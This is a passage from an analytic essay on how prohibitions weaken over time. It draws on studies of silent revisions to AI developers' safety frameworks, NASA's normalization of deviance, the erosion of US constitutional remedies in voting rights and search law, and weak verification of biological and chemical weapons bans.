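Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision. The other four were all from xAI, which published none. The eight pairs with an account contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The rate of unannounced change is therefore 64 percent on the strict reading, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, and 30 percent on the lenient one, which counts only the silent changes.

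Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 of which (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. On the strict reading, 70 percent of those 230 changes were silent, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies apparently mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear how they had changed it.

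None of this proves that the frameworks became weaker overall. Developers also added 173 commitments, which together with the 76 strengthenings slightly outnumber the 230 weakenings. Zhu gave every commitment the same weight, so abandoning a promise to stop training counts no more than holding a meeting half as often. Two large revisions by Anthropic account for 103 of the weakenings, although the share of weakenings is still 67 percent without them.

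Silent changes also undermine audits, because an auditor who compares a company's conduct with the current text will treat every earlier weakening as normal. Zhu would require developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy, which goes further than California's duty to justify revisions. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would also reveal the changes. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

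The study's main weakness is that language models did most of the coding. A system based on Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass, and Claude models also ran the reliability checks. Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, reviewed many entries, including every disputed one, but no other person coded independently. The models' codings mostly matched on whether a change was material and which way it went, but matched much less often on whether a company had announced it. When Zhu rechecked the disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The lenient rate is therefore the least reliable of the main results.

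### Grading the promises and the conduct

How much a framework can weaken depends on how much it promised to begin with. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of the same twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and gave firm promises more credit than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

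The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and the scores involve a good deal of judgment. The graders' organization, SaferAI, also helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. The benchmark found that most of the frameworks already used discretionary language about pausing development, which leaves little for companies to break or weaken.

A company can also fall short of a promise without changing its wording. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies, beginning in 2023. They turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately,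 agreed 76 percent of the time, and settled the remaining cases with their coauthors.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft, but a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some high scores are also misleading, since companies that don't generate audio or images received full marks for watermarking them. Because the study scored each company only once, we can't tell whether compliance was rising or falling. Measuring a decline would require scoring the companies every year with the same indicators.

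### Telling decay from learning

Loosening a rule can improve it, because companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience of the capabilities they were trying to control and probably set some thresholds in the wrong place. If a company gives no reasons for a change, outsiders can't easily tell whether it corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure. Published reasons help, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it ended its unilateral commitment to pause. But people can sincerely argue for a change that happens to suit them.

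A specific error in the old rule would be better evidence. For example, a company might show that models above its old threshold repeatedly failed when experts tried to use them for the dangerous task. It should also be possible to check whether the new rule serves the old one's purpose. Anthropic's framework once required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of progress in training) or after six months of further improvements. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months instead. Zhu coded this as a weakening, but the change would be fairly harmless if no model ever advanced by that much between reports without an assessment.

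The timing of a change can also suggest why it was made. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and xAI left them out of the final version in August. This looks like weakening, though a company may also discover that a threshold was poorly chosen only when a model reaches it.

If companies were only correcting errors, we might expect them to tighten rules about as often as they loosened them. Google DeepMind's latest revision, which strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, fits this pattern, but the overall figures do not. However, companies that wanted to look responsible may have started with stricter promises than necessary, in which case honest corrections would mostly loosen them.

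Google's repeal of its weapons ban looks more like a response to competitive pressure than the correction of a mistake. Competition makes such a ban harder to keep, but it doesn't show that the ban was wrong when Google adopted it. Google could reply that circumstances had changed, and that leaving democracies with worse weapons than their rivals would also do harm. That might be a good reason to abandon the ban, but an absolute prohibition is meant to rule out weighing one harm against another in this way.

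A clean safety record after a rule has been loosened is weaker evidence that the looser rule is safe than it seems. Suppose the looser rule creates a 2 percent chance of disaster with each new model. The company would still have an 82 percent chance of releasing ten models in a row without a disaster, and if it did, most people there would probably believe the old rule was too strict.

### Normalization of deviance

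The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case of this kind in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When engineers found damage after some early flights, they analyzed it, concluded that the rings had enough margin, and accepted the risk. When later flights caused more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed, and all seven people aboard Challenger died.

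Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. On her account, the managers followed their procedures, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one. They thought they were learning how much damage the rings could take, and they did not knowingly break safety rules to keep to the launch schedule.

This differs from the credibility problem, in which an enforcer recognizes a breach but decides that punishing it is not worth the consequences. At NASA, people stopped seeing the damage as a breach. An automatic penalty would not help if it depended on those same people to report a problem. Challenger is only one case, though, and we know how it ended. Other organizations may tolerate small deviations for decades without an accident, but researchers are much less likely to write books about them.

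AI developers may be particularly prone to weakening their prohibitions, because capabilities often improve gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, and the last did no obvious harm, there may be no single release that clearly crosses the line. Tests can also stop being useful before anyone agrees that a model is dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability for them to rule out the next danger level, so the company relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees.

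A prohibition can draw a bright line even when AI capabilities grow gradually, just as a speed limit works even though cars accelerate smoothly. Dangerous capabilities are harder to measure than speed, so it may be easier to write prohibitions about what developers do. For instance, a government could forbid companies to release any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power until an outside body has tested it. Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, but a company that released an untested model above that threshold would break the rule on a particular day, even if nobody could say when its models had become dangerous.

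## Rights without remedies in US constitutional law

A person harmed by an official who has clearly broken a rule may still have no remedy. The US Constitution forbids many things in firm language but rarely attaches a penalty, so courts and Congress have had to supply remedies, and have sometimes withdrawn them. The bans on racial discrimination in voting and on unreasonable searches went largely unenforced for decades, then each gained a nearly automatic remedy and later lost much of it.

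### The maxim and its limits

Shortly before he left office in 1801, President John Adams signed a commission making William Marbury a justice of the peace. Nobody delivered it, and James Madison, the new secretary of state, kept it. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice John Marshall held that Marbury had a right to the commission and that the law owed him a remedy. He quoted the English jurist William Blackstone's principle that "every right, when withheld, must have a remedy" (Open Casebook).

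Marshall limited the principle to duties that leave an official no choice. If the law gives an official discretion, he wrote, courts cannot examine how the official uses it. But if the law assigns a specific duty and a person's rights depend on it, the injured person can go to court. An absolute prohibition should therefore always come with a remedy.

*Legislative Calibration of Constitutional Remedies* points out that *Marbury v. Madison*, the case famous for promising a remedy for every right, gave Marbury none. The Court decided that it could not issue the order he wanted because the statute giving it that power conflicted with the Constitution.

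The legal scholar Richard Fallon (2023), in *Constitutional Remedies*, quotes the maxim that every right has a remedy and answers "Not quite." To get a remedy, a person needs a court with power to hear the case, a legal basis for suing, and a form of relief that the court can grant. Governments are usually immune from suits they haven't agreed to, and officials have their own immunities, so many victims of past violations receive no money. John Greabe observes that the modern Supreme Court often withholds damages to protect what it sees as the public interest, but treats orders to stop an ongoing violation as routine.

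Even those orders have become less certain. In 2021 Texas banned abortion once a doctor could detect cardiac activity, although Supreme Court precedent still protected abortion at that stage. Providers would normally have sued the state officials who enforced such a law. Texas instead left enforcement to private citizens, who could win at least $10,000 by suing anyone who performed or assisted an abortion. The Supreme Court largely let this design succeed. Providers could still raise the constitutional right as a defense, but they had to break the state law first and risk losing in court.

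In 1991, Fallon and Daniel Meltzer proposed a more modest principle, that the Constitution requires enough remedies to keep government "generally within the bounds of law". Under it, some victims can go without a remedy as long as officials mostly obey the law. Katherine Mims Crocker (2026), in *To Keep Government Generally Within the Bounds of Law*, recalls that she used to find this too weak, because "generally" can excuse so much. She now worries that courts will not achieve even that.

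### Ninety-five years without a working remedy

The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids the states and the federal government to deny or restrict the vote "on account of race". It specifies no penalty but gives Congress power to enforce it. Congress soon passed a law making it a federal crime to interfere with Black voters, but the Supreme Court struck down parts of the law in 1876, and Congress repealed most of the rest in 1894.

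Southern states excluded Black voters with rules that did not mention race. Until the start of 1903, Alabama's 1901 constitution let registrars enroll men of "good character" for life. Later applicants faced harder tests. The men registrars approved under the character rule were mostly white. Jackson Giles, a Black resident of Montgomery who had voted for decades, sued on behalf of himself and more than 5,000 others.

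In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court refused to help Giles. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the whole system was a fraud, as Giles claimed, the Court could not add his name to the fraudulent list. Holmes also doubted that a court could do much if most white people in Alabama intended to keep Black people from voting. He told Giles to seek relief from the state's people or from the political branches in Washington. Giles then sued for damages and lost again in 1904. The Court explained that if the registration rules were void, the registrars had no power to enroll him, so their refusal had done him no legal harm.

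Holmes had some reason to doubt the Court's power, but the remedy he recommended depended on the officials who had excluded Giles or on a Congress that had stopped trying to protect Black voters. The historian C. Vann Woodward recorded that the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

Winning in court did not necessarily secure the right to vote. In 1915 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma rule that spared most white voters a literacy test because of their ancestry. Oklahoma responded by giving the people it had excluded twelve days to register or lose the vote for life. The Court did not strike down that deadline until 1939.

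In 1957, Congress authorized the Justice Department to bring voting rights cases, but preparing one could take 6,000 hours of work on registration records, and officials who lost could switch to another discriminatory method. Black voter registration in Mississippi rose only from 4.4 to 6.4 percent between 1954 and 1964.

### How preclearance reversed the burden of delay

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in the places with the worst records and sent federal examiners to register voters in some of them. It also introduced preclearance, a form of prior approval for changes to voting rules:

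1. A formula identified the places covered. They had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964, and fewer than half of their adults had registered or had voted in that year's presidential election.
2. A covered state or county that wanted to change a voting rule, even the location of a polling place, had to submit the change to the US Attorney General or to a federal court in Washington.
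3. The state or county had to prove that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of racial discrimination.
4. Until it obtained approval, the old rule remained in force, and voters could ask a court to block the new one.

Under ordinary litigation, a discriminatory rule stayed in effect while its victims gathered evidence, whereas preclearance required the state to get approval before applying a new rule. Officials also gained less by replacing one discriminatory rule with another, because each replacement needed its own approval.

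Preclearance still left the Justice Department some discretion. If the Attorney General did not object within 60 days, the change could take effect, so inaction helped the state. In 2003 the department's senior officials approved a Texas congressional map even though career staff had concluded that it violated the Voting Rights Act. Preclearance also protected only the status quo. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a change had a forbidden effect only if it left minority voters worse off, so an old rule could remain however unfair it was.

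This table gives the percentage of voting-age people registered in the six southern states that the original formula covered in full:

| State | Black, 1965 | White, 1965 | Black, 1967 | Black, 2004 | White, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 19.3 | 69.2 | 51.6 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| Georgia | 27.4 | 62.6 | 52.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Louisiana | 31.6 | 80.5 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 75.1 |
| Mississippi | 6.7 | 69.9 | 59.8 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
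| South Carolina | 37.3 | 75.7 | 51.2 | 71.1 | 74.4 |
| Virginia | 38.3 | 61.1 | 55.6 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

Preclearance probably contributed little to the jump by 1967. States submitted few changes before 1969, when the Supreme Court read the requirement broadly, so the early gains came mainly from suspending the tests and sending examiners. *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (Ang 2019) better isolates the effect of federal oversight by comparing turnout in places that Congress brought under oversight in 1975 with turnout in places that stayed outside the system. It estimates that oversight raised turnout by 4 to 8 percentage points in the long run, mostly because more minority citizens voted.

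### Shelby County and its aftermath

Congress renewed preclearance four times, most recently in 2006, when the Senate voted 98 to 0. Shelby County, Alabama, then challenged it, and in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) the Supreme Court struck down the coverage formula 5 to 4. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that Congress was still treating states differently because of what they had done four decades earlier. The decision left the preclearance requirement in place, but without a formula the requirement applied almost nowhere.

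Roberts noted that the Attorney General had objected to 14.2 percent of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance but only 0.16 percent in the decade before the 2006 renewal. He took this as evidence that conditions had improved. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that abandoning a system because it was working was like discarding an umbrella in the rain because one was still dry. The objection rate alone can't show who was right, since it would fall whether officials had lost interest in discriminating or had stopped submitting changes they expected the Attorney General to block.

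Texas announced on the day of the decision that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had refused to preclear. North Carolina soon passed a law that required photo identification, shortened early voting and ended same-day registration. A federal appeals court struck down these provisions in 2016, finding that legislators had intended to discriminate against Black voters. Several of the provisions had already applied in the 2014 election, which the court could not rerun.

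Studies of the decision's wider effects disagree:

- Catalina Feder and Michael Miller (2020), in *Voter Purges After Shelby*, found that formerly covered places began removing names from their voter rolls at a rate 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points higher than other places did.
- Kyle Raze (2022), in *Voting Rights and the Resilience of Black Turnout*, found that the decision had not widened the gap between Black and white turnout.
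- The Brennan Center's *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout* (2024) followed voters through 2022 and found that the gap had grown almost twice as fast in formerly covered places as in comparable ones.

The later end date may explain some of the disagreement. Campaigns may also have worked harder to turn out voters where new restrictions angered them. In that case, turnout would understate the harm, because it would not reflect the extra effort voters and volunteers made to overcome the restrictions.

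After 2013, people challenging discriminatory voting rules relied mainly on Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which allows lawsuits anywhere in the country but requires challengers to prove their case. Congress had amended it in 1982 to cover rules with discriminatory results as well as discriminatory motives. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to reject a congressional map with a second majority-Black district. According to Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act*, the decision reduced Section 2 to a restatement of the Constitution's ban on purposeful discrimination. NOTUS reported that Justice Elena Kagan, in her dissent, called the ruling part of a "now-completed demolition" of the Act.

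Caleb Bedillion (2026) reported in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* that the Supreme Court's decision wiped out a court victory that was supposed to bring special elections for Mississippi's supreme court under fairer maps. Hansi Lo Wang (2026) lists state voting rights acts among the few remaining protections in *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights*. State acts help least where the state's own legislature is the problem.

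### Throwing out the evidence

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". The word "unreasonable" makes it partly a standard, though courts have added firmer rules, such as generally requiring a warrant to search a home.

In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors could not use papers that officers had taken from a man's home without a warrant. This became the exclusionary rule, which keeps illegally obtained evidence out of criminal trials. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment to the states in *Wolf v. Colorado* (1949) but, as Morgan Cloud (2007) recounts in *Rights without Remedies*, did not require them to adopt the exclusionary rule. It imposed that requirement in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), after Cleveland police forced their way into Dollree Mapp's home and the state prosecuted her for obscene material they found there.

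Encyclopedia.com's *Exclusionary Rule* illustrates the procedure with police who stop a driver for speeding and find cocaine in the glove compartment. Before trial, the driver asks a judge to suppress the drugs. If the judge finds that the police had neither consent nor good reason to search, the prosecution cannot use the drugs as evidence, even if this ends the case. In its strict form, the rule applied automatically, without anyone deciding whether the breach deserved a penalty.

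But exclusion is a weak penalty. *Forgotten Points in the "Exclusionary Rule" Debate* observes that it only deprives the government of some of the benefits of a violation and does not punish the violation itself. In the earlier numerical example, this means that the penalty F is no larger than the gain B. An officer who could not have found the evidence legally is no worse off if he searches and the evidence is excluded. The rule deters better when he could have obtained a warrant, since he then risks losing evidence that he might have used.

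The exclusionary rule does nothing for innocent people, because the police find no evidence to exclude. In *The Battle of Hudson Heights*, Akhil Amar endorses Justice Antonin Scalia's complaint about this mismatch between right and remedy. Amar writes that it would be "open season on the innocent" if exclusion were the only remedy.

### How exceptions replaced the rule

The Supreme Court began to treat exclusion as a tool for deterring police rather than part of the right itself, which allowed it to ask in each kind of case whether the deterrence was worth the cost. Three decisions show how far this went:

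| Case | What the police did | Why the Court admitted the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Leon* (1984) | Relied on a warrant that a judge should not have issued | The officers had acted in good faith |
| *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006) | Had a warrant, but waited only a few seconds after announcing themselves before entering | Exclusion cost too much, and other remedies could deter such entries |
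| *Herring v. United States* (2009) | Arrested and searched a man because of a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn months earlier | The mistake was isolated negligence, not deliberate or reckless |

In *Davis v. United States* (2011), the Court wrote that exclusion of evidence "does not automatically follow" from a Fourth Amendment violation (quoted in Michael Coenen, *Right-Remedy Equilibration and the Asymmetric Entrenchment of Legal Entitlements*, 2020). In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer illegally stopped a man, discovered an old traffic warrant, arrested him and found drugs. The Court admitted the drugs as evidence. The New England Law Review's *Utah v. Strieff* (2016) complained that the Court, when weighing the costs of exclusion against deterrence, had "time and again" found the costs greater.

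In *A Conservative House United* (2013), Cloud argues that even justices who disagreed about suppressing evidence had accepted the flexible balancing that let the Court narrow this remedy, so the Court's politics do not fully explain the change.

In *Hudson*, Scalia argued that excluding evidence had become less necessary because victims could now sue. One of his examples was *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), in which the Court first allowed a suit for damages against federal officers under the Fourth Amendment. Narcotics agents had searched Webster Bivens's apartment and handcuffed him in front of his family. Justice John Harlan wrote that for people in Bivens's position it was "damages or nothing", because there was no prosecution and therefore no evidence to exclude.

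The Court allowed two further kinds of claim by 1980 and then refused nearly every extension. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border alleged that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground and retaliated when he complained. The Court rejected his suit, partly because the Border Patrol had its own grievance procedure, although he had no right to take part in it or appeal its outcome. Fallon describes damages suits against federal officials as now almost impossible to win, and the Court indicated that it would decide *Bivens* differently today.

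A federal statute still permits suits against state and local officers. But qualified immunity protects officers unless they violated clearly established law, and Willett and Gordon (2022) describe it as arguably the main source of the gap between rights and remedies. Cities are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the injury. The Federalist Society's *Utah v. Strieff* therefore describes a civil suit as a long shot for someone in Strieff's position. The Court had relied on the availability of damages as a reason to narrow the exclusionary rule while making damages harder to get.

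### When the price of a remedy shrinks the right

One reason not to make every remedy automatic is that judges may respond by recognizing fewer violations. In *Rights Essentialism and Remedial Equilibration* (1999), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that judges consider the consequences when they define a right, rather than defining it first and then choosing a remedy. He wrote that rights depend on remedies "for their scope, shape, and very existence" (quoted by Fallon). If the only remedy for an illegal search is to free someone who is plainly guilty, a judge has a reason to call the search legal.

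The search cases considerably support this thesis. In the decades after *Mapp*, the Court held that passengers usually could not challenge the search of another person's car, and that police needed no warrant to search trash left at the curb. After weakening the exclusionary rule, the Court extended Fourth Amendment protection to phones and phone location records. It had also become easier for the Court to announce such protections without freeing anyone. Timothy Carpenter won the location-records case in 2018, but an appeals court upheld his conviction the next year because the investigators had relied in good faith on the law as it stood.

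But new technology would probably have led the Court to consider phones and location records anyway. The Court also broadened the Fourth Amendment in 1967, only six years after *Mapp*, when it held that listening in on a public phone booth was a search. The drawbacks of the remedy are evidently one influence among several on the Court's rulings. Research that the Court cited in *Leon* estimated that illegal searches led to the release of between 0.6 and 2.35 percent of people arrested for felonies. That share is small, but judges deciding whether to suppress evidence see each guilty defendant who might go free, and they rarely see the people whom police left alone because of the rule.

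Coenen explains that when courts adjust rights and remedies, total protection tends to fall rather than stay roughly stable, because a claimant must meet every requirement for relief, while the government needs to win on only one. Suppose a claimant must meet five independent requirements and has an 80 percent chance of meeting each. The chance of meeting all five is 33 percent. Removing one requirement raises it only to 41 percent, but making one impossible to meet lowers it to zero. A later court can therefore undo a decision that strengthens a right by changing any one of several doctrines, whereas restoring a weakened right may require changing them all.

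Fallon accepts that the idea of a right does not by itself entitle anyone to a particular remedy, but warns that rights without remedies become vulnerable where there is no political commitment to enforce them. Such rights might still guide conduct, since officials swear to uphold the Constitution and many would follow a clear rule because it is the law. But the years between *Wolf* and *Mapp* support Fallon's warning. Leonard Reisman, a New York deputy police commissioner, later explained that officers there had seldom sought warrants because courts would admit the evidence anyway, so "why bother?" After *Mapp*, the city had to retrain its police.

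The Fifteenth Amendment provides better evidence that an unenforced right has value. It did little for Black southerners in 1903, but it remained in the Constitution, and in 1966 the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold the Voting Rights Act. An ordinary statute might have been repealed by then. Still, this benefit came too late for Giles and most of the people on whose behalf he sued.

### Who could switch the remedies off

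Preclearance held for nearly half a century in places where officials had strong reasons to discriminate. An important reason was that new voting rules could not take effect until they were approved, so a state could not defeat the requirement by stalling or by inventing a new way to discriminate. An approval requirement for AI models would likewise make delay work against the developer, though it would also depend on the body that gives approval.

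The covered states could not end preclearance themselves, and Congress kept renewing it rather than repealing it. Five justices ended it by striking down its coverage formula. Congress can write a new formula, just as it can restore automatic budget cuts it has canceled, but either step takes a new majority. Legislative inertia, which would once have protected preclearance from repeal, therefore now hinders its return. In 2021 the House passed a bill to restore preclearance, but it stalled in the Senate.

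Because the Supreme Court had created the exclusionary rule and could define its limits, it could weaken the rule without abolishing it. It could add an exception whenever excluding evidence seemed too harmful, without ruling that the search had been lawful, and it did so in *Leon*, only 23 years after *Mapp*. The police could not grant themselves exceptions, but the judges who imposed the penalty knew each time that a guilty person might go free, and nothing obliged them to keep the penalty automatic.

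## Arms control bans without verification

Governments that sign an arms control treaty often have to find out for themselves whether the other parties are keeping it, and then decide what to do about a breach. They have no procedure like the hearing a judge can hold to find out what the police did before deciding whether to suppress evidence.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, both ban developing, producing and stockpiling a whole class of weapon. But only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

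| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Members exchange information voluntarily | Members must declare weapons and relevant factories |
| Routine inspections | None | OPCW inspectors visit weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Suspected breach | A member can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate | A member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state |
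| Power to stop the investigation | Any of the Council's five permanent members, by veto | Three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours |

A challenge inspection therefore goes ahead unless a large majority objects, whereas a single state can block an investigation of biological weapons.

### How Biopreparat grew under the ban

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site verification. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions while negotiating the final text. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and doubted their military value, which helps explain why it accepted a treaty it could not verify.

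At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. According to NDU Press (2016), the new program used genetic engineering to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet program by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

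In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation but had no right to inspect the site, and some American scientists found the Soviet account plausible. A complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto.

The Arms Control Association has argued that a challenge inspection would have forced the Soviet Union to defy the treaty openly by barring access, and that the attention might have restrained its later build-up. That is possible, but Britain and the United States avoided a public confrontation even after they had better evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. The two governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, partly because they wanted his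 cooperation on other matters. Russia did not officially acknowledge the program until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had violated the treaty.

The Soviet Union had decided to cheat before the treaty took effect, so this is not really a case of a ban weakening over time. For most of the period, discretion over penalties also made no difference, because other governments could not prove a violation. They had good evidence only after 1989, and then chose to act quietly.

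Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have used its complaint procedure only once, in 2022, when Russia alleged that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

### Why the verification protocol failed

Several governments tried to add verification to the treaty after the Cold War. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the United States blocked formal negotiations in 1991, arguing that no international body could verify compliance. It agreed only to a study by scientific experts. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, with a mandate to find measures that were "reliable" but also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024).

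The resulting draft would have required members to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it on July 25, 2001. According to International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001), he said the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

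He objected that the inspections were too weak to catch cheaters and too intrusive for honest laboratories. Both can be true, because equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can remove the evidence quickly. Occasional visits might therefore reveal a company's trade secrets without revealing a weapon.

Other governments thought the draft flawed but reasonable, and some wanted to adopt it without the United States. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, reports that the chairman, Tibor Tóth, saw no sense in continuing without a country that had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. That December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating process. Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that the proposal caused such an uproar that delegates suspended their conference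 on its last day.

### What the chemical weapons inspectors achieved

The OPCW's record is much better. By about 2013 it had conducted 5,076 inspections in 86 countries, according to IDSA (2013), an Indian defense institute. In July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. With that, eight states had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared, a total given by NACWC, the Indian authority for the convention.

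Russia and the United States held about 95 percent of the chemical weapons declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying them. The other members let them continue under closer reporting instead of penalizing them. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The treaty survived, probably because inspectors could see that both countries were still destroying their weapons. The delays fit the view of Chayes and Chayes that many treaty violations come from a lack of means or time.

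The inspectors have been less successful with undeclared weapons. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stocks, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury. Britain did not demand a challenge inspection. No member ever has, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A government that demands one risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may retaliate with a demand of its own. The procedure is close to automatic once a member demands an inspection, but members have discretion over whether to demand one.

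### Syria: how proof and punishment came apart

In August 2012, President Barack Obama said the United States would reconsider its role in Syria's civil war if it saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He called this a red line, but did not say how many weapons would cross it or what he would do in response.

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States estimated that more than 1,400 died. Obama prepared to strike Syrian forces, then asked Congress for approval after the British parliament voted against taking part. Congress seemed likely to refuse. Before it voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

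Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. An air strike would probably have destroyed far less. Obama's decision not to punish the chemical attack therefore achieved something valuable, though Syria would hardly have agreed to give them up without the threat of force.

The Security Council also resolved to impose measures if Syria broke the agreement. Any measure needed another vote, which Russia could veto, so the consequence was less automatic than it sounded. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided that problem by letting UN sanctions return unless the Council voted to stop them.

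Further attacks followed, and investigators eventually attributed several of them to the Syrian government:

| Attack | What investigators found | What other states did |
|---|---|---|
| Three chlorine attacks, 2014–15 | A joint UN–OPCW team blamed the government in 2016 | The United States sanctioned 18 Syrian officials in January 2017; Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in February; the European Union added sanctions of its own in March |
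| Sarin in Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | The joint team blamed the government in October 2017 | The United States had bombed an air base within three days of the attack; Russia later vetoed renewal of the team's mandate |
| Sarin and chlorine in Ltamenah, March 2017 | A new OPCW team blamed the air force in 2020 | OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 |
| Chlorine in Douma, April 2018 | The OPCW team blamed the air force in 2023 | The United States, Britain and France had bombed chemical weapons sites a week after the attack |

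The military strikes came before the inspectors had reached a conclusion. The 2016 findings led the United States and the European Union to sanction individual Syrians, but Russia's veto stopped the Security Council from imposing sanctions binding on every UN member. Whether Syria faced heavier penalties depended mostly on that veto and on who held power in Washington. The OPCW's 2020 findings also led to a penalty, but it took a year to impose and deprived Syria of little more than its vote in the organization. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after April 2018. The strikes may have helped, but the government had also retaken most of the areas around Damascus by then.

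Inspectors had long suspected that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete, and the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 gave them a chance to check. *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that they verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026. The OPCW had restored Syria's rights the month before, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026).

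### Why states refuse inspections

States rarely agree to arms inspections, even though inspections look cheap compared with an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections intrusive enough to reveal cheating may also show a rival where to aim its missiles.

In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while another watches. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a deal deters secret arming if

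[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before the other side can react, τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is what the two states together gain from the deal, G is what the cheater gains by becoming armed instead of being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most that the cheater can expect to lose, because the other state will end the deal if it sees either the attempt or the finished weapon. The right side is the temptation to cheat. A bigger military gain raises the temptation, so it also raises the level of monitoring, τ, that the deal needs.

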